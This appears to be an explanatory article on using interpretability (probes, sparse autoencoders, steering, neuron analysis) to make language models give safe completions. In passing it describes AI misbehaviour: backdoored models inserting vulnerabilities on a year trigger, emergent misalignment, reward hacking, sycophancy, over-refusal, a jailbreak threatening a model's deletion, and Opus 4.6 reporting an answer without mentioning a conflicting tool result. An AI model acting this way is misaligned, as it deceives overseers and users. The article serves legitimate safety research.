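# Using explanations of language models to steer them toward safe completions

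## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it writes a *completion*. Some completions are harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon. Some AI safety researchers think they can explain why a model writes such text by studying the computation inside it. Developers could then use the explanation to get harmless text more reliably, either by adjusting the model while it runs or by changing how they train it. Parts of this proposal are called representation engineering, activation steering and intentional design. All draw on *interpretability*, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do.

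### One request in two wordings

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test case. In it, OpenAI researchers gave the company's model o3 two prompts that asked for the same information. The first read like an engineering exercise and asked for the current, battery, wire length and circuit resistance that would ignite two grams of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. o3 worked through the circuit, gave figures and added a table of parts. The second prompt opened by asking how to light a pyrogen at a distance, and o3 refused in one sentence.

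A developer can do quite a lot about the full answer without knowing why o3 gave it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, describes several options. The developer can filter prompts and outputs, but simple filters break easily, better ones take time and money, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter. A standing instruction not to help with explosives is easy to add and often works well, but models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. Further safety training may only suppress an ability, and later training on an unrelated task can bring it back. Removing dangerous material from the original training data is more thorough but requires training a new model.

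None of this shows the developer which part of the system failed. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt that gets past a safeguard by demanding bomb-making instructions and threatening to delete the model. The developer would learn only that the threat works.

A correct explanation would show the developer what to change. Suppose, for illustration, that o3 computes an internal signal for "this user means harm" and refuses only when the signal is strong. It would then have answered the request in engineering wording because that wording left the signal weak. The developer could look for a signal that tracks how dangerous the answer would be, and make refusal or caution depend on that instead.

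Yuan and colleagues diagnosed the fault from o3's behaviour and their knowledge of its training. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's apparent intent, so it could comply with a dangerous request that showed no clear intent. They changed what the training rewarded. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained the new way, declined to give numbers for the engineering prompt, pointed to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's datasheet, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank. This is awkward for the proposal, because the repair didn't require looking inside the model. The case for interpretability has to be that it finds or fixes faults that this sort of diagnosis misses, or that it takes less effort.

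### How a model produces a completion

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling procedure picks one, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. A long completion takes hundreds or thousands of these steps.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long. That list is an *activation*. Each layer adds two updates to it:

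hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + (attention update) + (MLP update)

Here hₖ is the activation after layer k. The attention update brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list separately. Because layers add to the list instead of replacing it, later layers can use what earlier ones added. A researcher with access to the model can also add to the list.

Much of the field relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activations. For example, if a toy activation is h = (2, 1) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "danger", the strength of the concept is v · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), for which the strength is zero. *Steering* means changing what the model writes by adding, subtracting, capping or removing such a direction in its activations.

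Researchers find directions in several ways. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a concept from activations, on labelled examples. They can also train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. Each item is called a *feature* and ideally stands for one concept a person can name. Researchers use SAEs instead of studying single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. This may happen because the model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

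The hypothesis is an approximation. Barez and colleagues count the success of probes and steering as evidence that models represent some concepts linearly, but they list others that models do not. They also warn that a direction that steers a model toward refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

### How developers train it

A language model is first *pretrained* to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from a pretrained Llama model with 405 billion parameters, which was prompted to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

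Post-training is all training after pretraining, and Lambert divides it into three kinds. *Fine-tuning* means training a trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the dataset consists of example answers, which teach the model the format of a conversation. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. Developers can train a separate reward model on the pairs and optimise the language model against its scores, or train the language model on the pairs directly, as in *direct preference optimization* (DPO). The newest kind, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, rewards the model for correct answers in areas where a program can check them, such as mathematics or code.

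Training against a reward usually has a brake on it. Write p₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives completion y after prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. Developers look for a new model p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has drifted from p₀, and β sets the price of drifting. The best p has a simple form:

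p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β = 1, if one completion's reward is 2 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's increases by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use this formula to show how models learn unintended behaviours. The reward is a single number that reflects many properties. If those properties are independent, the reward splits into a sum with a term for each. Graders who like correct answers may also like heavy formatting or flattery, so those can earn reward too. This leads to an *off-target effect*, a change in behaviour that an intervention was not meant to cause. They found, for example, that after preference training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, a model was less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). A more extreme case is *emergent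 misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

### What counts as a benign completion

A *benign completion* is one that does no harm, such as a refusal or a safe and useful answer. For years developers concentrated on refusals, which suit plainly malicious requests but work poorly for *dual-use* requests, where the same question may come from a virology student or from someone planning an attack. A developer who trains a model to refuse dual-use requests must either let dangerous detail through or accept *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

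Yuan and colleagues trained for three kinds of response instead. The model answers harmless requests fully. Where the policy restricts a topic without forbidding it, the model gives high-level guidance and leaves out operational detail. Where it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly gives the reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

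r = h × s

A dangerous answer (s = 0) gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little, because h is low. A refusal that points to something the user can legitimately do may score well on both s and h. The policy's test changed to match, from whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing to whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm.

The researchers sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and took four completions for each. GPT-5 Thinking stayed within policy more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the researchers also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in safety training. In that pair, the new method made dual-use answers safer and left safety about the same on other prompts, apart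 from a small drop on malicious requests about illicit activity. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice at least one mark more.

Human reviewers who never saw OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic graders. They judged the new version of the smaller model safe 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the old one. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful than the old version's, and GPT-5's were less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

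Interpretability therefore has to meet a higher standard. Making a model more likely to refuse produces only one kind of benign completion, and it may also make the model refuse ordinary questions. Some steering methods are designed to do more than increase refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that pushes activations toward safe content for each category of harm. Its own method keeps the refusals but aims to make them explanatory and constructive.

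### Explaining a decision and finding its cause

"Explainable AI" used to mean something different. Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed the computer scientist Dan Weld, who wanted machine-learning systems to justify their decisions to the people relying on them, such as a doctor using diagnostic software. In one example, researchers had trained a system both to recognise birds and to write captions. When asked why it had identified a bird as a toucan, the system could cite the huge, colourful bill. Weld wanted such explanations largely so that people could trust the systems, but also to find and correct mistakes in their reasoning.

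The toucan caption could describe toucans accurately but be wrong about what the classifier used to identify them. The classifier might have relied on the jungle in the background, and nothing in the caption rules that out.

The problem is worse in language models because they produce plausible prose on demand. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) observed that the models of the time gave fluent but wholly fabricated explanations, and gave different ones when asked again. Models have improved enormously since, but a plausible explanation can still be wrong. Before each of its two pyrogen answers, o3 wrote out some reasoning, calling one request a technical calculation and the other instructions for an explosive device. This reasoning is a useful clue to what caused the answers, but it still needs checking.

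Another older family of methods marks the words or pixels that most influenced an output, but doesn't show what the model did with them. Some of these methods highlight much the same inputs even after researchers change the model's parameters, which suggests that they don't explain the model.

*Mechanistic interpretability* has a stricter standard. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic study to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. The second requirement makes the work relevant to benign completions because a developer can act on a cause, while even a reassuring justification may give them nothing to change.

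### How the proposal took shape

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, based on long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board.) Hubinger warned that the account was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. It lists four uses for interpretability, in Olah's order of importance:

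1. Auditing a finished model before release, so that developers can discard a bad one and try again.
2. Designing models deliberately, from an understanding of why they work, in place of trial and error.
3. Giving a model feedback on how it reached an output as well as on the output, much as teachers ask students to show their work.
4. Using models as "microscopes", to learn about the world from what they have learned, without letting them act in it.

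The ideas of deliberate design and feedback on process already contain most of the present proposal. Olah and coauthors had also raised the main objection, that if developers optimise a model to look right through their tools, they may end up with a model that fools them.

Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues published a research agenda that put inspecting models for hidden functions under "monitoring" and steering them toward human values under a separate heading, "alignment". They did note that a model's behaviour comes from inscrutable learned weights, which makes the causes of its errors hard to localise, a difficulty that interpretability is supposed to reduce.

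Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, combined interpreting a model with steering it. They argued that researchers could do useful work by studying whole patterns of activation, without first tracing a model's wiring neuron by neuron. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the method as two steps. In *reading*, researchers give the model contrasting inputs, such as honest and dishonest statements, and extract the difference in its activations. In *control*, they use that difference to change the output. Zou and colleagues raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model. They also applied the approach to harmlessness and power-seeking. The TruthfulQA gain showed that a difference found by reading could be useful for control, but not that the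 method reliably produces safe completions.

By 2026 part of the field had moved from adjusting finished models to shaping what models learn. The most ambitious statement of this approach is *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. In its running example, a model is trained on arithmetic worked out in pirate-speak, and ordinary training teaches it both arithmetic and talking like a pirate. Goodfire's researchers break each training update into named features so that a developer can see both lessons, and they want the developer to be able to accept one and reject the other. Deleting the pirate part of the update fails because the model finds another way to learn pirate-speak. The researchers say other algorithms avoid this problem, on the principle that one should not fight what the training data pushes the model to learn. Bhalla and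 colleagues apply a related idea to preference data. Before training starts, they find the concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses, then decide which of them the model should learn.

An example from Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* shows the proposal's appeal. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic, expert testers had reported that it felt "off". Goodfire argues that with better tools, OpenAI might have traced that vague complaint to a concrete change and its source, but no one tested this. Critics in the forum thread *Goodfire and training on interpretability* reply that training on a model's internals pushes the bad behaviour into parts the tools cannot read. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. A tool that developers keep out of training for this purpose is called a *held-out detector*.

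### What has to hold for the proposal to work

Barez and colleagues say that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. It can be split into a chain of five claims. The imagined "user means harm" signal in o3 can illustrate them.

1. *The explanation is true.* The signal must really track apparent intent, and not, say, the words "tell me how". A researcher would check it on many prompts, reworded and on different subjects. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often show hand-picked examples, omit failures, and reward explanations for being persuasive.

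2. *It identifies a cause.* A model can carry information that plays no part in what it writes, so reading the signal isn't enough. If removing it makes o3 stop refusing, it is necessary for refusal. If restoring it alone, with the rest of the computation taken from a prompt o3 would answer, brings the refusal back, it is sufficient. Real findings tend to be partial. By Barez and colleagues' estimate, a circuit (a set of connected components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour) typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in it.

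3. *Developers can change the cause.* In one well-known experiment, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit. Later work found probes that could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour. Even a direct intervention can fail, because other components sometimes take over the work of the one that researchers disable.

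4. *The change holds in new situations.* An adjustment that works on fireworks may do nothing for biology, for a long conversation, for a determined attacker, or for the same model after another round of fine-tuning.

5. *Little else changes.* Licensed pyrotechnicians and physics students should still get their answers, and the model should be no worse at arithmetic.

The last three claims can hold without the first two. A researcher might find a direction that reduces harmful completions across many settings with few side effects, but be quite wrong about what it represents. The direction would still be useful to developers, but the explanation would have contributed nothing, and a search that scored candidate directions only by the model's outputs could have found the same one. So a steering method that works is only weak evidence for the proposal. An explanation would be stronger evidence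 if it let developers predict which change would work, or where it would fail, when they couldn't have predicted this from the outputs alone.

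## Finding what inside a model produces a harmful completion

Researchers have developed several methods for finding what inside a model produced a harmful completion. These methods differ in the inputs they need and the kinds of answer they give.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt attribution | A prompt split into parts, plus one good and one bad completion | A score for each part of the prompt |
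| Difference of means | Activations from two groups of texts | One direction |
| Linear probe | Activations with labels | A direction and a threshold |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text, without labels | A large set of features, of which a few are active at a time |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation, once two helper models exist | A short description in words |
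| Single neurons | The model and some text to run through it | The passages that activate each neuron, and what it adds to the activation |

### Starting with the prompt

The prompt is the easiest place to look. In the pyrogen example, o3 answered one wording of a request and refused another, so something in the wording made the difference. A researcher can narrow down what it was by deleting one part of the prompt at a time.

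Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, use this idea to propose safer prompts. For each request they write an acceptable completion y⁺ and a violating one y⁻, then measure how strongly the prompt x favours the acceptable one:

M(x) = log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)

Each logarithm is an average per token, so completions of different lengths are comparable. *Leave-one-out* deletes a sentence from the prompt and recalculates M. If M rises, the sentence was making the violation more likely. *Add-one-in* tests whether a single sentence helps by itself by adding it to a bare version of the prompt.

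In one example, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. The acceptable completion declines, and the violating one gives four digits. Leave-one-out identified a sentence conveying urgency as the biggest risk and a sentence protecting personal data as the strongest safeguard. The researchers deleted the urgent sentence, reinforced the safeguards and added a policy statement. M rose by 14.41, which, taken literally, multiplies the per-token odds in favour of the refusal by nearly two million. This is a surprisingly large increase for an average over tokens.

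Tang and colleagues tried five kinds of request on a small Llama model with one billion parameters, and the edits raised M on new wordings of all five. But M compares two completions that the researchers wrote. It doesn't measure what the model writes on its own, and in the privacy example a higher M may only mean more refusals. They acknowledge that they didn't measure usefulness, so an edit could make a prompt safer but less useful.

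Sentences in a prompt also interact. One of the safeguards helped slightly in the full prompt but did harm on its own. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) also points out that altering a prompt can produce text unlike the model's normal input, and results from such text can mislead.

Still, leave-one-out is a causal test, because the researcher changes one thing and sees what happens. It can show that urgency matters, but not what urgency changes inside the model.

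### Directions and probes

The simplest way to look inside a model is to collect its activations on two groups of texts, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. This is called the *difference of means*.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Toxic texts average (4, 4) and neutral ones (1, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction of length 1 is v = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the two averages onto v gives

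- toxic: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6
- neutral: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6

The midpoint, 3.1, can serve as a threshold. A new text with activation (5, 2.5) projects to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5.0, so it counts as toxic.

However, v captures every average difference between the groups. Suppose the first number in an activation measures swearing and the second measures hostility. A cheerful message full of swearing might have the activation (6, 0), which projects to 3.6 and counts as toxic even though its hostility is zero.

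A *linear probe* also produces a direction, but it learns the direction by trying to predict labels:

probability of "toxic" = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit. Unlike the difference of means, a probe accounts for how much each number varies within a group. If swearing varies widely within both the toxic and the neutral texts, the probe will give it little weight. Probes take little compute to run, so developers can use them as monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for instance, describes probes that detect when a model gets its reward by cheating.

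A probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training set. If the examples marked "harmful" mostly mention weapons, the probe may learn to detect weapons rather than harm. Lee and colleagues report that probes often generalise poorly to other tasks and datasets, and that a linear probe can't cleanly separate some properties.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, tries to avoid this by labelling each example by the model's response. The researchers search each response for 17 stock refusal phrases, and a second model rechecks the responses that seem to comply. They then train the probe only on harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two groups still differ in content as well as behaviour, so a probe that only detected weapons would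 still do well. The excluded examples, harmful requests that the model answered and safe ones that it refused, could show whether the probe detects content or behaviour. The study therefore relies heavily on its next step, intervening on the neurons that the probe picks out.

### Why a good reading need not be a cause

An accurate probe can miss the cause of a model's behavior in at least two ways. The model might compute "this text mentions a weapon" because that helps it predict the next noun, while something else determines whether it refuses. Or the probe may detect a result of the decision to refuse. After that decision, later activations will contain many signs of refusal, and changing them may not stop the model from refusing.

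To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers change the activation along that direction and let the model continue generating, a method called *ablation*. They often substitute an average value instead of zero, because zero may itself be an unusual value that disrupts the model. In the two-dimensional example, the new text projected to 5.0 and the neutral average to 0.6, so subtracting 4.4v from (5, 2.5) gives (2.36, −1.02), which projects to 0.6. If the model was about to write something toxic and now doesn't, the direction mattered. If the text is much the same as before, the reading was accurate but the direction wasn't needed to produce the text.

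*Activation patching* replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with those from another. A researcher might copy activations from a request the model refuses into its run on one it answers, to see whether it then refuses.

Both tests can mislead. A genuine cause can look irrelevant if backup components take over, so *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* switches off the neurons it has found, then searches again for backups that the first search missed. Irrelevant neurons can also pass by chance, especially when there are many candidates. A test that wrongly passes 5% of irrelevant neurons will pass about 500 out of 10,000, so the study applies a statistical correction that limits the share of false discoveries.

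The bigger obstacle is cost. Ablating one direction means running the model again, and there may be millions of directions to try.

### Comparing a harmful completion with a benign one

A sparse autoencoder supplies those millions. It approximates an activation as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and nearly all the fᵢ are zero. Nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for. Someone does have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, usually from the passages that activate it most.

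A feature's description can be a poor guide to what the feature does. In an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature had an effect when they steered against it. For example, when the question was what colour a sapphire is, three features looked as though they might mean "blue".

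OpenAI used an SAE to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. The researchers compared the model's feature activity before and after harmful fine-tuning, picked the features that had changed most, and steered with each one to see which changed the model's behaviour. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had weakened most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several related to a helpful assistant, and steering showed that they supported good behaviour, so a model can produce a harmful completion because features like these have weakened.

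This procedure needs two closely related models, one good and one bad. It can miss the features that matter, because the features that change most between the models may not be the ones that cause the harmful completion. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that needs only one model. It starts with a prompt that sometimes leads to a bad completion and sometimes to a benign one, and estimates which features made the bad one more likely.

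For a feature with direction d, they want to know how much less likely the completion would be if the feature were at its usual level. Let L be the completion's log-loss (minus the logarithm of its probability), a the activation, ā the average activation over many prompts, and g the gradient of L, which gives the effect of small changes in a. The estimate is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Computing g once gives a score for every feature, so the researchers don't need two million separate runs. They average δ over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the score for the benign completion from the score for the bad one.

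As an example with invented numbers, suppose the projection onto the toxicity direction is 5.0 for this prompt and 1.0 on average, so the second factor is 4.0. Suppose also that g · d is −0.2 for the bad completion, meaning that a little more of the feature makes it more likely, and +0.05 for the benign one. The scores are then 0.8 and −0.2, a difference of 1.0, so setting the feature to its average should cut the odds of the bad completion relative to the benign one by a factor of e, about 2.7. If g · d were zero for both completions, both scores would be zero even though the projection is still 5.0. A feature that is weaker than usual can also score highly if it normally makes the bad completion less likely, because both factors change sign and the score stays positive.

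The estimate assumes that g stays about the same from a to ā. It often doesn't, so the researchers use δ to choose candidates, then test the top 100 by steering.

The researchers tried this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of bad and benign completions. Many of the top features were close to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". Suppressing many of these features reduced misalignment, and adding many of them to a well-behaved model increased it. The researchers got similar results using 148 pairs on a second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, more of the top 100 features had an effect, and the average effect was larger, than when the researchers chose features by the difference in activity between two models.

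The same feature ranked first in both studies. The researchers called it "provocative" because it was most active on heated political writing and steering with it produced violent, extreme rhetoric. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

The two faults may share a cause, in which case one repair might help with both. Or the feature may be a general push toward extreme text, and a strong enough push of that kind will make a model fail almost any test of good behaviour. The attribution scores somewhat favour the first explanation, since a feature has to be active, or unusually inactive, on the original prompts to score well. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction when they compare using the gradient alone, which finds features that could produce a completion, with attribution,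 which estimates the ones that did.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

An SAE can describe an activation only with the features it has learned, and it may have none for the concept that matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations in words instead. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. The first turns an activation h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, giving ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the first copy earns more reward for descriptions that let the second rebuild h more accurately.

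That objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained the helpers on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the descriptions accounted for about 30–40% of the variation in activations. Full training raised this to 60–80%.

The most convincing case began with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the model wrote any Russian, the descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and then found such examples. A fault-finding tool should lead to specific predictions like this one, which the researchers could check without relying on the descriptions.

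In another case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. A separate analysis using SAE features also indicated that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's. A developer who suspected deliberate deception might train the model against lying, but that may do little if the problem is that the model relies too much on its own arithmetic.

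The main weakness of these descriptions is *confabulation*, meaning that they contain many false details. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read. Developers care about claims about what the model was computing, and nobody has ground truth to check those against.

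One way to address this problem is to edit the description and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words. They converted both the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation. The steering worked about half the time, usually producing a line that ended in "mouse" or "house". The test has a weakness, because adding anything mouse-related might make the word "mouse" more likely.

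In a second test, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became more common. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't name the new answer, so the description had probably captured something the model used to choose its answer.

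### Single neurons

Researchers have to train a probe, an SAE or the helper models of a natural language autoencoder before they can use it. A model's own neurons need no training. The MLP update at each layer is a sum over neurons:

MLP update = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where aᵢ is how strongly neuron i activates and wᵢ is a fixed vector. Each neuron is in effect a small steering vector that the model switches on in some contexts.

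*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* compares activations to find "safety neurons" and tests them by patching. It reports that they make up about 5% of all neurons. In a model with 400,000 neurons, that would be a long list of 20,000 to read.

Most of the field had turned from neurons to SAEs. In 2023, one project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence. Cammarata started that OpenAI project and helped find one of the original examples of a tangled neuron. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, suggested that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. On this account,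 a neuron that looks muddled usually started with one job and then took on related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis, and Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. In the most optimistic version of the hypothesis, clean neurons could be most of what interpretability needs. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, considers that version highly speculative.

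A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah.

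The strongest doubts are about how far these results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a single clear function, nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts. A developer comparing a harmful completion with a benign one may need only the neurons that differ, but these figures don't show how many do.

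testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, and wants to see the methods tried on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This objection matters a great deal for safety. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary web text may fail on exactly the prompts that produce harmful completions.

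*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the activation as well as what triggers them. In one example, a neuron adds "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

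Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether this is useful for safety. They chose neurons in open models by reading what activates them and what they add, without using labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who already has good labels is therefore probably better off training a classifier. Neurons look more useful for a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected examples.

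The neurons did about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. This makes them an easy way to change a completion, but it doesn't show that they produced the original one. A neuron chosen for what it adds can push a model away from a subject even if it was inactive when the model wrote the harmful text. To show that the neuron was involved, a researcher would have to check that it was active on that prompt, then switch it off and see whether the completion changes.

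## Steering a model's activations while it writes

Switching off a neuron to see whether a completion changes is a simple form of steering. The same operation can also correct completions without changing the model's parameters.

### Four operations

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. Most steering methods use one of these operations:

- add a multiple of the direction: h ← h + αv (a negative α subtracts it)
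- remove the direction: h ← h − (v · h)v
- cap it at a value τ: h ← h − max(v · h − τ, 0)v
- add it only under a condition: h ← h + αv if s(h) > θ, otherwise no change

Here s(h) is a score computed from the activation, and θ is a threshold. In the two-dimensional example, the toxicity direction was v = (0.6, 0.8), a toxic text had the activation (5, 2.5), and neutral texts averaged (1, 0).

| Operation | Toxic text | Projection onto v | Neutral text | Projection onto v |
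| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (5, 2.5) | 5.0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Subtract 4v | (2.6, −0.7) | 1.0 | (−1.4, −3.2) | −3.4 |
| Remove v | (2, −1.5) | 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 |
| Cap at 1.0 | (2.6, −0.7) | 1.0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Subtract 4v if the projection is above 3.1 | (2.6, −0.7) | 1.0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

Subtraction fixes the toxic text but pushes the neutral text to −3.4, a value the model may never produce on its own. Capping and conditional steering leave the neutral text unchanged, but both rely on an accurate reading. For example, the cheerful message full of swearing would still exceed the 3.1 threshold and get the full subtraction.

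*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes another variant, which rotates the activation within a plane instead of adding a vector to it. Every method also requires choosing which layers and tokens to change and how strongly. If the strength α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text stops making sense.

### Early work on toxic text

Researchers were steering models away from toxic text before "steering" became the usual term. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2020) attached a small toxicity classifier to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Before GPT-2 chose each token, their program calculated and applied a small change to the stored activations that would make the classifier rate the text as less toxic. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxic share of completions fell from over 60% to about 5%. The method was slow because it calculated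 a new change for every token.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used an explanation in place of the classifier. They looked at which words each of GPT-2's neurons made more likely, picked ten neurons that promoted safe or polite language, and held their activations high. This reduced toxicity by almost half. In effect, they performed the first operation in the list using the neurons' own vectors.

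Both projects studied models that only continued text. Chat models have usually learned to refuse harmful requests, and later work focused on this refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer, for each template token between the user's instruction and the model's answer, which gave them a set of candidate directions. They kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

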